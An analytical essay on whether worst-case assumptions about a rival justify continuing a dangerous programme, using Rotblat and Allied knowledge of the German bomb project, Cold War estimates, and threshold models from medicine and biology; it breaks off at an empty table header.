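# Worst-case reasoning about a rival's capabilities as a reason to keep working on a dangerous programme

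## The argument and its premises

Worst-case reasoning about a rival means basing decisions on the worst the rival might be capable of, rather than on what it is most likely capable of. Governments use it to decide whether to continue a weapons programme, and scientists and engineers use it to decide whether to stay in one. It matters most late in a programme, when the evidence of the rival's progress has weakened but the work and its dangers continue. People who joined because an enemy might get there first then need a reason to stay, and they commonly argue that underestimating the enemy would be far worse than overestimating it. Physicists made this argument during the Second World War, American planners made it through much of the Cold War, and a similar one now appears in debates about competing with China in artificial intelligence.

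Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, began work on an atomic bomb in Liverpool in 1939. Fear of the Germans was his only reason, he says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989. He thought that if Hitler had a bomb, the Allies would need one too, so that they could threaten to retaliate. When he reached Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb, at the beginning of 1944, he saw at once that his fear was "ungrounded", as he recalls in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*. The Americans were putting enormous resources into the work, with their industry intact, and were still far from finishing, while Germany was losing the war. By his own standard he should have left. But he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut", so he kept working, unhappily, until he learned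 towards the end of the year that Germany had given up its project.

Laid out in steps, the reasoning that kept Rotblat at Los Alamos looks like this:

1. We cannot rule out that the rival is close to the capability.
2. Being wrong by underestimating the rival would cost far more than being wrong by overestimating it.
3. Continuing the work reduces the cost of underestimating.
4. When the costs of error are this unequal, one should act on the worse possibility.
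5. So one should continue while any real doubt remains.

Steps 1 to 4 are premises and step 5 is the conclusion. Rotblat never put the argument so formally, but setting it out in steps lets a person accept some and reject others. Two people who both dislike the conclusion may find that they object to different steps. "Continuing" can mean that a government keeps running a programme it started because of a rival's threat, or that one person keeps working in it.

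### The two errors

Two facts matter to the argument, whether the rival is close and whether the work goes on, and they combine in four ways.

| | The rival is close | The rival is far off, or not trying |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The programme answers a real threat | Overestimation: the programme brings its costs and dangers, and there was no threat to answer |
| Stop | Underestimation: the rival gets the capability and meets no answer | The work ends, and security does not suffer |

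Underestimation means acting as if the rival is far from the capability when it is close. Overestimation means acting as if the rival is close when it is far away or not trying. Both words describe conduct here, though in ordinary speech they describe beliefs. In 1944 Rotblat correctly believed that Germany would not get the bomb, but he kept working as though it might, so by these definitions he was overestimating Germany.

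### What each step needs

Premise 1, that nobody can rule out a rival who is close, is easy to satisfy. Well-placed people have underestimated rivals before. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project (the American bomb programme), expected the Soviet Union to need 20 years to build a bomb. Soviet scientists, with help from spies, tested one four years after Hiroshima, as Rotblat recounts in *Menacing monster with 70,000 heads* (Times Higher Education, 1996). But "cannot rule out" applies equally to a rival with an even chance of success and a rival with one chance in ten thousand. A decision should depend on the size of the residual uncertainty, which is the probability that the threat is real given all the available evidence. For the German bomb, the historical question is how small that probability had become by 1944, given what Allied scientists and intelligence officers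 knew.

American intelligence officers in the Cold War held premise 2 almost word for word. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter that the CIA published about its own record, Raymond Garthoff explains that they leaned towards the most plausible worst case because an underestimate "could bring disaster and defeat", while an overestimate, "it was believed", would only bring too much insurance. He was right to qualify the claim, because insurance costs money and can also do harm. The bomb that physicists began as insurance against Hitler destroyed two Japanese cities. "We needed the bomb so that it would not be used", Rotblat wrote in Times Higher Education, and then conceded that the physicists had been wrong about that. Premise 2 therefore needs a full account of the harm overestimating can do, including the dangers of the technology itself, based on the effects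 each error has had in practice.

Continuing the work reduces the harm from underestimating a rival only if some mechanism connects the two. Rotblat's mechanism was deterrence, which would have worked only if the Allied bomb was ready in time and the threat of retaliation could restrain Hitler. Garthoff points to a different weakness. American estimators treated Soviet intentions and capabilities as "given" and, with rare exceptions, did not consider that Soviet programmes might be partly a reaction to American ones. In terms of the table, they assumed that the choice of row does not affect the column. If continuing makes the rival hurry, the work helps to produce the threat that justifies it. Premise 3 therefore depends on what happens when both rivals assume the worst. For an individual physicist, it also depends on how much staying or leaving can affect what is at stake for the country.

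Most of the difficulty lies in premise 4. Stephen Brooks, in *Dueling Realisms* (1997), compared two schools of thought about how states behave. Neorealists, who follow the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, hold that states act on the mere possibility of conflict. The school Brooks called postclassical realism holds that states act on the probability of conflict, and so will sometimes give up a little military readiness for a large economic gain. Brooks found three grounds for the neorealist view: war can be ruinous, nobody can be certain of another state's intentions or count on them staying the same, and a state's own defences are its only sure protection. These roughly match premises 2, 1 and 3, in that order. Brooks objects that all three can be true without requiring a rational state to adopt a worst-case view, and that neorealists simply assume it will. If Brooks is right, premise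 4 does not follow from the other three, and anyone who relies on it needs a separate argument about how to choose under uncertainty.

Officials have mostly asserted premise 4 without arguing for it. In the *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, Robert McNamara (1967) said as Secretary of Defense that "Security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case". The word "plausible" means that probability still counts for something. Vice-president Dick Cheney went further two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to an account that the journalist Ron Suskind read out on PBS. If there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaida towards a nuclear weapon, Cheney said, the government had to "treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". Perhaps the stakes do justify acting at 1 percent, but showing this would take a calculation that compares the harm of acting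 needlessly with the harm of failing to act, and finds the probability at which acting becomes worthwhile. Premise 4 needs either such a calculation or a sound rule of choice that ignores probability.

Premise 4 can also be applied twice without anyone noticing. According to Garthoff, nobody in Washington directly asked whether policy should deal with the most likely Soviet threat or the most dangerous one. That was a question for policymakers, but intelligence officers sometimes answered it for them by hedging their estimates. A policymaker who adds a margin of safety to such an estimate is hedging it a second time. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, counted worst-case analysis among the popular cures for intelligence failure that are either impractical or "mixed blessings", because they create new problems while solving old ones.

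Only the word "real" in "any real doubt" limits the conclusion. Garthoff writes that between 1946 and 1952 American analysts made a series of worst-case estimates of when the Soviet Union would be capable of attacking the West. They usually put the date a year and a half to two years ahead, and it moved back as the years passed. Someone who reaches step 5 by reasoning this way could stay on the programme for ever, unless some finding would count as enough to stop. Step 5 depends on whether any such finding exists.

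### Capability, progress and intention

A worst-case assumption about a rival may concern what it can do, how far it has got, or what it intends. People who say "we must assume the worst" often shift from one of these to another.

Abbot Smith, in *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, a paper written inside the CIA, defined a capability as a course of action within a foreign nation's power which would affect American security if the nation carried it out. Saying what a nation can do is safer than predicting what it will do. In Smith's example, Britain could conquer Iceland, but American estimates don't mention this because the conquest would serve no British objective. Some military teachers held that a commander must treat every enemy capability as sure to be used. Smith called this doctrine "somewhat academic" and doubted that any competent commander had ever strictly followed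 it. But he saw why it appeals, since analysts can usually establish that a nation is physically unable to do something but rarely that it is politically or morally unable. Few would have guessed beforehand that Tito, the communist leader of Yugoslavia, would be capable of turning against Stalin. Someone who wants to be safe therefore relies on capability and disregards intention.

Smith also distinguished between gross and net capabilities, a distinction that affects how bad a worst case looks. A gross capability is what a nation could do if nobody resisted, and a net capability is what it could do against the opposition it would meet. Military intelligence officers traditionally reported gross capabilities. In that sense, it was correct to say that the Soviet Union could launch a general war, even if doing so would have been suicide.

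When a technology is still under development, the argument also depends on the rival's progress, since a country may have the scientists and factories to build something but have barely started. The physicists who began the British project inferred Germany's progress from its capability. Their calculations had shown that a bomb was feasible, and Rotblat writes in Times Higher Education that it was "natural to assume" that German scientists had reached the same conclusion. In fact, by his account, errors in theory and experiment had all but ended the German project by 1942. His worst case in 1944 concerned capability instead. He worried that a shortcut might let Germany build a bomb with far fewer resources than the Americans were using.

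The "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans feared that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, shows how worst-case assumptions can fill in for missing information. Soviet engineers tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, so there was little doubt about the capability. That December, an American intelligence estimate allowed for as many as 500 of them in place by mid-1961. Garthoff gives the actual figure in 1961 as four, because Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better missile before deploying in numbers. The estimators knew little about Soviet production or whether Moscow meant to press ahead at full effort, and they tended to assume the worst.

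A threat is real only if every part of it is, so the probabilities of the parts multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an even chance that a rival has the means to build a weapon. If it has them, there is a one in five chance that it is close to finishing, and if it is close, an even chance that it would use the weapon to attack or coerce. The probability that all three are true is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5 percent. Someone who assumes the worst on each point separately, perhaps with good reason each time, treats a 5 percent chance as a certainty.

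### Two arguments that resemble it

Someone who thinks the rival is probably ahead or close is making an ordinary estimate. If the estimate is right, the case for continuing does not require one error to be much worse than the other, because the most likely situation already supports it. Anthropic, the American AI company, makes this kind of estimate when it writes that Chinese AI laboratories are "not far behind" on model intelligence and are limited by computing power, not talent. One can check such an estimate, and if it is wrong, the argument based on it fails, whereas worst-case reasoning is meant to hold even then.

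Rotblat seems to have moved from an estimate to worst-case reasoning. The assumption he found natural at the start was an estimate of what the Germans could do. By 1944 he no longer believed it, but the remaining doubt kept him doing the same work. He told the story more than once, always decades later, and the versions differ. In the essay that the museum excerpts as *Rotblat Account*, he simply revises his estimate in light of the evidence, reasoning that if the Americans were taking so long, his fear of the Germans being first was "groundless".

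The other related view is that we must win whatever the rival does, which requires no estimate of the rival's capabilities. Writers in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, have criticised a version of this view, the idea of an AI race "that must be won at all costs", partly on the ground that a race has a finish line and competition in AI has none. McNamara's speech is a mixed case. He said he did not believe the Soviet Union was trying to acquire the ability to destroy American forces in a first strike, but that the question was "in a sense" irrelevant because the United States would keep its power to retaliate regardless. His argument still depended on Soviet capabilities, which determined how large the American force had to be, but no longer on Soviet intentions.

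One way to tell which argument someone holds is to ask what they would do on hearing that the rival had probably given up. Someone relying on a plain estimate would no longer have a reason to continue. A worst-case reasoner would ask how likely it was that the rival had given up, and might well stay until the news was firmer, as Rotblat did. Someone who believed they must win regardless would carry on. Some people at Los Alamos had reasons that had never depended on Germany, or no longer did. The reason for staying that Rotblat heard most often was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Groves had remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

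## What Allied scientists knew about the German bomb

How much doubt Rotblat could reasonably have had in 1944 depends on what the Allies had learned about Germany by then. American estimates at the time gave dates for a German bomb, not probabilities. It is still possible to estimate roughly how likely a reasonable person would have thought Germany was to have a usable bomb before the war in Europe ended, though someone else weighing the same evidence might double or halve the figure.

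### Fission and the Einstein letter

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, bombarded uranium with neutrons and discovered fission, the splitting of the atom's nucleus. Each split releases energy, and if it also releases enough neutrons to split further nuclei, the reaction sustains itself. Hahn published at once, so physicists everywhere had the same starting point. Within a week of hearing the news, Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, had sketched a crude bomb in his Berkeley office, according to Houghton's dissertation on American atomic intelligence, *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013). In June 1939 the physicist Siegfried Flügge asked in a German scientific journal whether anyone could exploit nuclear energy on a technical scale.

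In August 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had applied for a patent on the chain reaction five years earlier, drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and had Albert Einstein sign it. Extremely powerful bombs, they wrote, were "conceivable – though much less certain". They had little evidence about Germany beyond the fact that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and that Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, an able German physicist, was the son of a senior diplomat. The US government treated the danger as remote. By Groves's estimate, it had spent only about $300,000 on fission research by November 1941.

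In 1939 that was not unreasonable. For Germany to have a bomb in time, a bomb had to be possible, Germany had to make a full effort, and the effort had to succeed before the war ended. If each of these had a one in three chance, given that the earlier ones held, the probability of a German bomb in time was about 4 percent.

### The summer of 1942

By the summer of 1942 American scientists thought a bomb was almost certainly possible, and that if they could build one, so could the Germans. This frightened them more than any news from Germany did. Most of what they knew about Germany was already old, as Houghton points out. The new information came from their own laboratories, where they had concluded that a bomb would need less uranium than they had thought six months earlier and would explode with about three times the force.

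Allied scientists had solid grounds for thinking Germany could build an atomic bomb. Germany had uranium, strong industry, and Werner Heisenberg, whom many physicists considered the best theorist still working in Europe. It also controlled Europe's only working heavy-water plant, at Rjukan in Norway. Heavy water slows neutrons, which helps sustain a chain reaction. Peter Debye, a Dutch physicist who had run the leading physics institute in Berlin, arrived in America in 1940 and told colleagues that practically everyone in Germany who knew about atomic physics was going in and out of his old institute.

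Where Allied scientists lacked information about the German programme, they relied on assumptions. In June 1942 Harold Urey, the chemist who had discovered heavy water, wrote that it was "unsafe to assume" the Germans had been less efficient than the Americans. He assumed they had a year's head start, so if the Americans needed two years to get a plant running that could separate U-235, the explosive kind of uranium, the Germans would have one in a year. He based this estimate on the American timetable and used no information from Germany. The physicist Eugene Wigner used a similar method and reached much the same date. Arthur Compton, who was supervising the early work on the bomb, warned that the Germans "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943".

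Rumours filled some of the gaps. On 1 June Szilard told Compton that a friend had heard from the son of a German physicist that the Germans "got a chain reaction going". By mid-July Compton was citing "apparently reliable information" of a German chain reaction, very likely the same story, and warning that Germany might soon drop radioactive material on British factories. Some scientists on the project sent their families out of Chicago because they expected an attack there on Christmas Day. The Germans never achieved a chain reaction.

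In June 1942, while these letters were going round, the German scientists decided against a crash programme. They judged that separating uranium was too difficult in wartime and turned to reactors. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Albert Speer, the armaments minister, later recalled the physicists telling him that production was at least two years away even with the fullest support. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on arms races that began with a mistake about the rival, puts the estimate at three to four years. It adds that Germany was short of raw materials and labour, and that Heisenberg could not rule out a bomb igniting the atmosphere. Heisenberg later put total spending on nuclear research at about 5 million marks, compared with 200 or 300 million for rockets.

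None of this reached the Americans. That December Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science, reported to the vice-president and the army's leaders that "almost no real information is available", but he thought it entirely possible that Germany was six months or a year ahead. Given what he knew, a fair estimate might have been a two-in-three chance that Germany was making a full effort, and an even chance that a full effort would succeed in time. Together these give a one-in-three chance of a German bomb in time, which was not negligible.

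### Groves's planning rule

Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942 and of all American atomic intelligence a year later. In his memoir *Now It Can Be Told*, he describes the rule that guided planning in those years. "Unless and until we had positive knowledge to the contrary", he wrote, the Americans had to assume that Germany's most competent scientists and engineers were working on an atomic programme with the full support of their government and the full capacity of German industry. Any other assumption "would have been unsound and dangerous".

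Groves's rule puts the burden of proof entirely on anyone who thinks Germany is not building a bomb. It also assumes that the project has Germany's best scientists, the government's full backing and all of German industry, though the Allies had good evidence only for the scientists. The words "unless and until" allow evidence to overturn the assumption, but Groves did not say how much evidence that would take, and it is hard to prove that a secret project does not exist.

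American analysts were learning a good deal about German rockets and almost nothing about German uranium, and they took the lack of information to mean that the uranium project was more secret, and so more important. German physicists were still publishing articles on isotope separation, a subject that American censors had closed, and the analysts concluded that the Nazi government was allowing this to mislead them. As Wellerstein notes in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013), the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov worked out in 1942 that the Americans must have a nuclear programme because they had stopped publishing on fission. By the same reasoning, the analysts could have inferred that Germany probably had no such programme because its physicists were still publishing.

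The weight that the lack of evidence for a large German project deserved depends on how easily Germany could have hidden one. Suppose there were two chances in three of a full German effort, and that such an effort had an even chance of going unnoticed through 1943. Hearing nothing then lowers the probability of a full effort from two in three to one in two. If a full effort would certainly have gone unnoticed, the probability stays at two in three. Analysts who explain every missing sign as secrecy in effect assume perfect concealment. The Allies had some reason to doubt that they could find a plant. Bush had tried in 1942 by looking for unusual electricity use, and had learned that Germany had enough spare power to supply a plant without any visible sign. But assuming an even chance of going unnoticed already makes a generous allowance for concealment. If a full effort had one chance in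 four of finishing in time, with the war now going against Germany, the probability of a German bomb, as judged at the start of 1944, was about one in eight.

Groves still feared that the Germans would find "relatively simple solutions" to problems that the Americans were finding hard, and no search for factories could settle this. Oppenheimer told Robert Furman, who ran Groves's foreign intelligence, that a German scientist might find a way to separate uranium "in his kitchen sink". Groves also thought that Germany could make plutonium, the other bomb material, quickly and cheaply if it ignored safety and exposed Jewish prisoners to the radiation. The people running the project therefore shared Rotblat's fear of a shortcut. They had little evidence that Germany had found one, but that did not rule it out.

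Groves did not apply his worst-case rule to Japan. In memoir passages reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *120 kilograms of heavy water were being delivered to the Nazis* (2025), he writes that the Americans made no appreciable effort to find out about Japanese atomic work. He saw "not even the remotest possibility" that Japan had enough uranium, and he thought its industry too weak and its qualified physicists too few. He adds that getting information out of Japan would have been extremely difficult, which explains why he did not look but is not evidence that there was nothing to find. So he applied the rule only to a rival he already judged capable, and such judgements could be wrong, as they were about the Soviet Union after the war.

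### Alsos and the Strasbourg papers

Because information was lacking, Groves sent the Alsos mission, a small team of soldiers and scientists, to collect it. The team followed the Allied armies through Europe, beginning in Italy in December 1943. Two Italian physicists, Edoardo Amaldi and Gian Carlo Wick, told the Americans that they had done no atomic work for Germany. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014), they suspected that a German bomb would have taken at least a decade. Wick had talked with German physicists in Germany in June and July 1942, while the German government was scaling the project down, but neither man had direct knowledge of German fission research.

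Meanwhile, the Allies had attacked the heavy-water plant. Norwegian commandos wrecked its heavy-water section in February 1943, bombers followed in November, and the Germans gave up on repairs. This too lowered the odds of a German bomb. Still, when the army landed in Normandy in June 1944, some American officers carried Geiger counters in case Germany used radioactive material against the troops.

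At the end of August 1944 the mission found the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. German scientists had used his laboratory during the occupation, and he told the Americans that they had made very little progress and were nowhere near a bomb. In the extracts in Isegoria's *Militant, at any event, after the armistice* (2025), Groves writes that he was unsure how far to trust him. But Joliot-Curie was the only witness so far who had worked alongside the Germans during the war, and he agreed with the Italians. By then, one in twenty would have been a cautious estimate of the chance of a German bomb.

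That autumn brought what Groves calls "our biggest scare to date". Aerial photographs of Bisingen, a small town near where Heisenberg was living, showed labour camps, railway spurs and power lines built within about two weeks. Nobody knew what the site was for, or whether Germany had begun its own version of Oak Ridge, the vast American uranium plant in Tennessee. Then British mining experts recognised equipment for extracting oil from shale. The fear was reasonable, and ordinary technical knowledge ended it quickly. The episode suggests that the Allies could spot large construction when they knew where to look, so the lack of any sign of a uranium plant elsewhere deserved more weight than it got.

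In November 1944 the Alsos mission reached Strasbourg, where its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, and a colleague read captured papers that included correspondence with Heisenberg. In an account quoted by HistoryNet, Goudsmit recalled that the papers showed Germany had no bomb and "was not likely to have one in any reasonable time". Germany had not even begun to separate U-235. Groves accepted that Hitler had heard about the possibility of a bomb in 1942 and that the work was still experimental in late 1944. He wrote that the papers "greatly increased our belief" that a sudden nuclear surprise was improbable.

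Suppose someone had put the chance of a German bomb at 1 in 20 before seeing the Strasbourg papers, and judged such papers 20 times as likely to turn up if the Germans were far from a bomb as if they were close. The papers would then lower that chance to about 1 in 400. They could have been planted, but Germany would have had to leave them in an office it was about to lose, on the chance that the right physicist would read them.

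Later evidence was consistent with the papers. In February 1945, Germany sent a list of technical questions about American heavy water and reactors to a radio station that it believed its own agent was running, but which the FBI secretly operated. Wellerstein remarks that the questions were basic, and that the people asking them did not realise the Americans were already running industrial reactors without heavy water. In April, Groves's men found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore near Stassfurt. Groves told General Marshall, the army's chief of staff, that while the ore was missing "we could not be sure" that the enemy was not preparing atomic weapons, and that its capture seemed to remove "any possibility" of a German bomb. Germany surrendered on 7 May.

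### Why Rotblat left and others stayed

Rotblat thought of the bomb in Poland in February 1939. He felt that building weapons was not a scientist's job and tried to put the idea out of his mind, but he worried that German scientists might have fewer scruples. He told an interviewer for the National Security Archive that he argued with himself all summer, until the invasion of Poland convinced him to begin work on the bomb to deter Hitler. He had no evidence that Germany was making one, and hardly anybody outside Germany had any at the time.

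At Los Alamos, Rotblat knew less about Germany than Groves did. He stayed only because the Germans might have found a shortcut to a bomb, and late in 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their project long before. In his essay on leaving, he also wrote that the war in Europe was going to end before the American bomb was ready, so the bomb could no longer deter Hitler even if Hitler was close to having one.

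When he asked to leave, the security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He discredited the file by refuting its dates, but the intelligence chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. The official reason was that he was anxious about his wife, who was in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944 without having explained his argument to his colleagues.

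Rotblat later collected other scientists' reasons for staying, and none of the reasons he reports is that Germany might still get the bomb. Some were curious and wanted to see the test before debating whether to use the bomb. Some expected it to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped once Germany was no longer a contender, but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let someone else decide how their work was used. Rotblat himself had left, and he wrote this about forty years afterwards, so he may be too hard on the majority.

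### Was the worst-case assumption sound?

In 1942 the possibility of a German bomb was a good reason to work on an Allied one. Germany had the scientists, the materials and a motive, the odds of a German bomb were perhaps one in three, and an Allied programme begun then had a real chance of being ready in time. *Are you really in a race?* treats the whole contest as a mistake, because the Germans had decided against a crash programme before the Manhattan Project properly began. The history is correct, but the Americans could not have known about the German decision, so their own decision could be sound even though it rested on a belief that turned out to be false.

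The stronger criticism of the Allies is that they were slow to investigate the German programme. Scientists with no training in intelligence relied for a year on guesses and rumours, and the first Alsos team reached Italy about eighteen months after Compton's warning. A government that bases a programme on the worst case should spend heavily from the start on finding out whether it is true.

The usual defence of the Allied leaders is that they could not have known the state of the German bomb programme earlier, and much of it is convincing. Ordinary spies did not know enough physics to recognise what mattered, and teaching them would have risked giving away the Allied project. Groves forbade an agent to enter the area where Heisenberg was working, because the Germans might have learned more from capturing the agent than he could have learned from them. The best evidence was in Paris and Strasbourg,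 and the Allies had to liberate those cities to get it.

The British may have known more. By the summer of 1942 they had learned from a source at the Norwegian plant that its heavy water was going to only two addresses, according to Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account that treats this as confirmation that the German work was still experimental. This falls short of confirmation. American work in the spring of 1942 was also small-scale research scattered among universities, and it became an enormous programme within months. Stronger evidence may have come from Paul Rosbaud, a British spy who, according to a 1986 book by Arnold Kramish, reported the German decision to give up on a bomb. But Harry Lustig, in *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, calls Kramish's account thinly documented. When Lustig wrote, the British secret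 service would not say whether it had a file on Rosbaud. According to an article from the Federation of American Scientists, the British made no great effort to alert the Manhattan Project's scientists, who did not accept what they were told. If so, the Americans could have known sooner, and they did not partly because they were already reading good news as a trick.

In 1943 this defence still covers Allied leaders fairly well, and by the autumn of 1944 it hardly covers them at all.

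In December 1944 the assumption was no longer sound, because the Strasbourg papers supplied the positive knowledge to the contrary that Groves had asked for. Germany had not begun to separate uranium, so it could not have had a bomb within months, even though its offensive in the Ardennes that month showed that the war was not over. The ore that worried Groves until April was useless without plants that nobody had found. Germany was therefore no longer a good reason to go on building the bomb, though it still made sense to keep hunting for the ore, since that took few resources and also kept it from the Soviet Union.

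The work went on because its purpose had changed. *The Race for the Bomb*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, quotes Wellerstein describing a gradual shift from a deterrent against Germany to a weapon for striking first, with Japan as the target. Szilard, who had done as much as anyone to start the project, objected to the change. In July 1945 he and about 70 other scientists petitioned the government not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender, and reminded it that they had begun the work as a defence against the Nazis.

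## How unequal error costs set a threshold for action

By the end of 1944 a reasonable person might have put the chance of a German bomb at about 1 in 400. People sensibly insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that, so a chance this small is not necessarily too small to justify building a weapon. Whether it is depends on how bad each mistake would be. From that we can calculate a threshold probability, and continuing makes sense only if the chance of a German bomb is above it. Premise 4, the step about acting on the worse possibility, needs a calculation of this kind.

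Let p be the probability that the threat is real. The cost of a mistake is its regret, meaning how much worse the chosen option turns out than the best option would have been in the same circumstances. If the threat is real, the best option is to continue, and someone who stops has a regret of U, for underestimation. If there is no threat, the best option is to stop, and someone who continues has a regret of O, for overestimation. The right choice has no regret in either case. On average, then, stopping brings a regret of p × U and continuing brings a regret of (1 − p) × O. Continuing is better when

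pU > (1 − p)O, or, rearranged, p > O/(O + U).

The fraction on the right is the action threshold. The option with the smaller average regret also has the higher expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two regrets, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. If the error-cost ratio, U divided by O, is 19 to 1, the threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5 percent. If it is 999 to 1, the threshold is 0.1 percent. When the two regrets are equal, the threshold is 50 percent, the ordinary standard of "more likely than not".

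The formula can also be used in reverse, since someone who continues at a given probability must, to be consistent, think the ratio is at least as large as the one in the table. The German entries use rough estimates of what the evidence supported at each date.

| Chance that the threat is real | Ratio at which continuing breaks even | Case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 2 to 1 | German bomb, summer of 1942 |
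| 1 in 8 | 7 to 1 | German bomb, start of 1944 |
| 1 in 20 | 19 to 1 | German bomb, September 1944 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 to 1 | Cheney's "1 percent" |
| 1 in 400 | 399 to 1 | German bomb, after the Strasbourg papers |

To justify working on the bomb in 1942, a physicist only had to believe that leaving Hitler's bomb unanswered would be more than twice as bad as running the Allied programme for nothing. By December 1944, it had to be nearly 400 times as bad. Some people would have accepted even that. But U includes only the harm from a German bomb that continuing the Allied programme would prevent, and this had shrunk too, because the American bomb was likely to come too late to deter Hitler.

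A 1 percent chance of a threat can justify acting if acting needlessly would do less than a ninety-ninth of the harm of failing to act. It cannot justify treating the threat as a certainty, as Cheney's rule does. A government may reasonably accept losses up to the full harm it would avert if the threat is certain, but only up to a hundredth of that harm if the threat's probability is 1 percent.

### Treatment thresholds in medicine

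Doctors face the same choice when they consider treating a patient who may not be ill. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, worked out when a doctor should withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the simplest version of the model, in which no test is available. The benefit, B, is how much better off treatment leaves a sick patient, and the harm, H, is how much worse off it leaves a healthy one. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). This is the same formula in different letters, because B is the regret from leaving a sick person untreated and H is the regret from treating a healthy one. If a drug helps the sick nine times as much as it harms the healthy, a doctor should give it when the probability of disease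 is above 10 percent.

Djulbegovic and colleagues rank the model among the most significant advances in medical decision-making. But they say doctors have not used it widely, because its thresholds tend to look implausible compared with the ones doctors actually apply.

Deciding whether to continue a weapons programme in its later years resembles deciding whether to stay on anticoagulants after a blood clot in a vein. These drugs prevent new clots but can cause serious bleeding. For the first three to six months, the benefit is so clear that nearly any rational patient takes them. After that, the risk of another clot falls substantially, and whether to continue depends on how that risk compares with the risk of bleeding, even though the treatment was right at the start.

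The threshold in this example is the harm of treatment divided by the share of new clots it prevents. Suppose 2 patients in 100 bleed seriously, a bleed is as bad as a clot, and the drug prevents 80 percent of clots. Treatment is worthwhile if the risk of a clot exceeds 2.5 percent. If the drug prevented only 20 percent of clots, the threshold would be 10 percent. A weapons programme that will probably finish too late is like the weaker drug, and the threat must be more likely to justify it.

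When a test is available, Pauker and Kassirer use two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor neither tests nor treats. Above the higher one, the doctor treats without testing. In between, the doctor tests and acts on the result. For a government, the equivalent of a test is gathering intelligence. Suppose that continuing needlessly would cause a loss of 1, stopping wrongly a loss of 19, and an investigation that settled the question for certain a loss of 0.1. Investigating then has a lower expected loss than stopping if the probability that the programme is needed is above about 0.5 percent, and a lower expected loss than continuing if that probability is below 90 percent.

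Real investigations settle less than this, so they are worthwhile over a narrower range. They can also be dangerous, as some medical tests are. Groves kept an agent away from Heisenberg for this reason. An investigation helps with the decision only if some possible result would change it. The Alsos mission's findings were no help in deciding whether to continue for a planner who meant to build the bomb regardless.

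### False alarms in natural defences

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies the calculation to the body's defences, such as panic, vomiting and cough. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they make toast because a detector that missed a fire could kill them. In Nesse's example, an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories and an attack would lose it the equivalent of 10,000, so it should flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 percent. Nesse gets this threshold by dividing 100 by 10,000. The formula looks different but gives the same answer, because an animal that flees from a real lion still uses the 100 calories. Its regret from staying put is therefore 9,900, and 100/(100 + 9,900) is 1 percent.

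When a noise is right at that threshold, 99 flights in 100 are false alarms, even though the animal is behaving as it should. The share is lower for louder noises, which are more often lions. Nesse's *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* works out a fuller model in which an attack is 1,000 times as bad for the animal as a flight. In that model, half of all flights are false alarms if lions make half of the noises, and 89 percent are if lions make only a tenth. When Nesse doubled the average difference between the two kinds of noise, making them easier to tell apart, the share fell to 65 percent, and the animal still missed fewer than one lion in a thousand. These figures are illustrations, because he found no data on how well real animals tell the two apart.

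People who correctly set a low threshold will therefore often fear threats that turn out not to exist, as the Allied physicists of 1942 did. So will people whose threshold is much too low. A smoke detector that has gone off a hundred times without a fire may be well adjusted or broken, and nobody can tell which without some idea of how often fires occur and how much harm each false alarm does.

The principle depends on responses that do little harm and use few resources. Nesse points out that some bodily defences become catastrophic when they go too far. A high enough fever can cause seizures, and diarrhoea can cause fatal dehydration. In such cases the body does better to err towards too weak a response. Small losses can also add up, as with the ban on parking beside fire hydrants. The chance that a fire engine will need a particular hydrant on a given day is less than 1 in 100,000. Nesse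 suspects that towns would be safer if they put parking meters there and gave the money to the fire department. A weapons programme has both problems, because it uses resources every year and could itself end in disaster.

### When the programme is itself dangerous

Suppose a rival's monopoly on a weapon would cause a loss of 1,000, the programme causes a loss of 1, and continuing the programme would prevent all the harm from the monopoly. If the threat is real, stopping leads to a loss of 1,000 instead of 1, so U is 999. If it is not real, continuing leads to an unnecessary loss of 1, so O is 1. The threshold probability that the threat is real is therefore 0.1 percent.

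Suppose the programme itself also has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster of size 1,000, through an accident, a theft or use of the weapon by its builders. This adds 20 to the expected loss from continuing, which becomes 21 whether or not the threat is real. O rises to 21, U falls to 979, and the threshold is 21/1,000, or 2.1 percent. Someone who puts the threat at 1 percent was well above the earlier threshold and should have continued, but is now below the threshold and should stop.

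| Chance that the programme causes a disaster | Size of the disaster | Average cost of continuing | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
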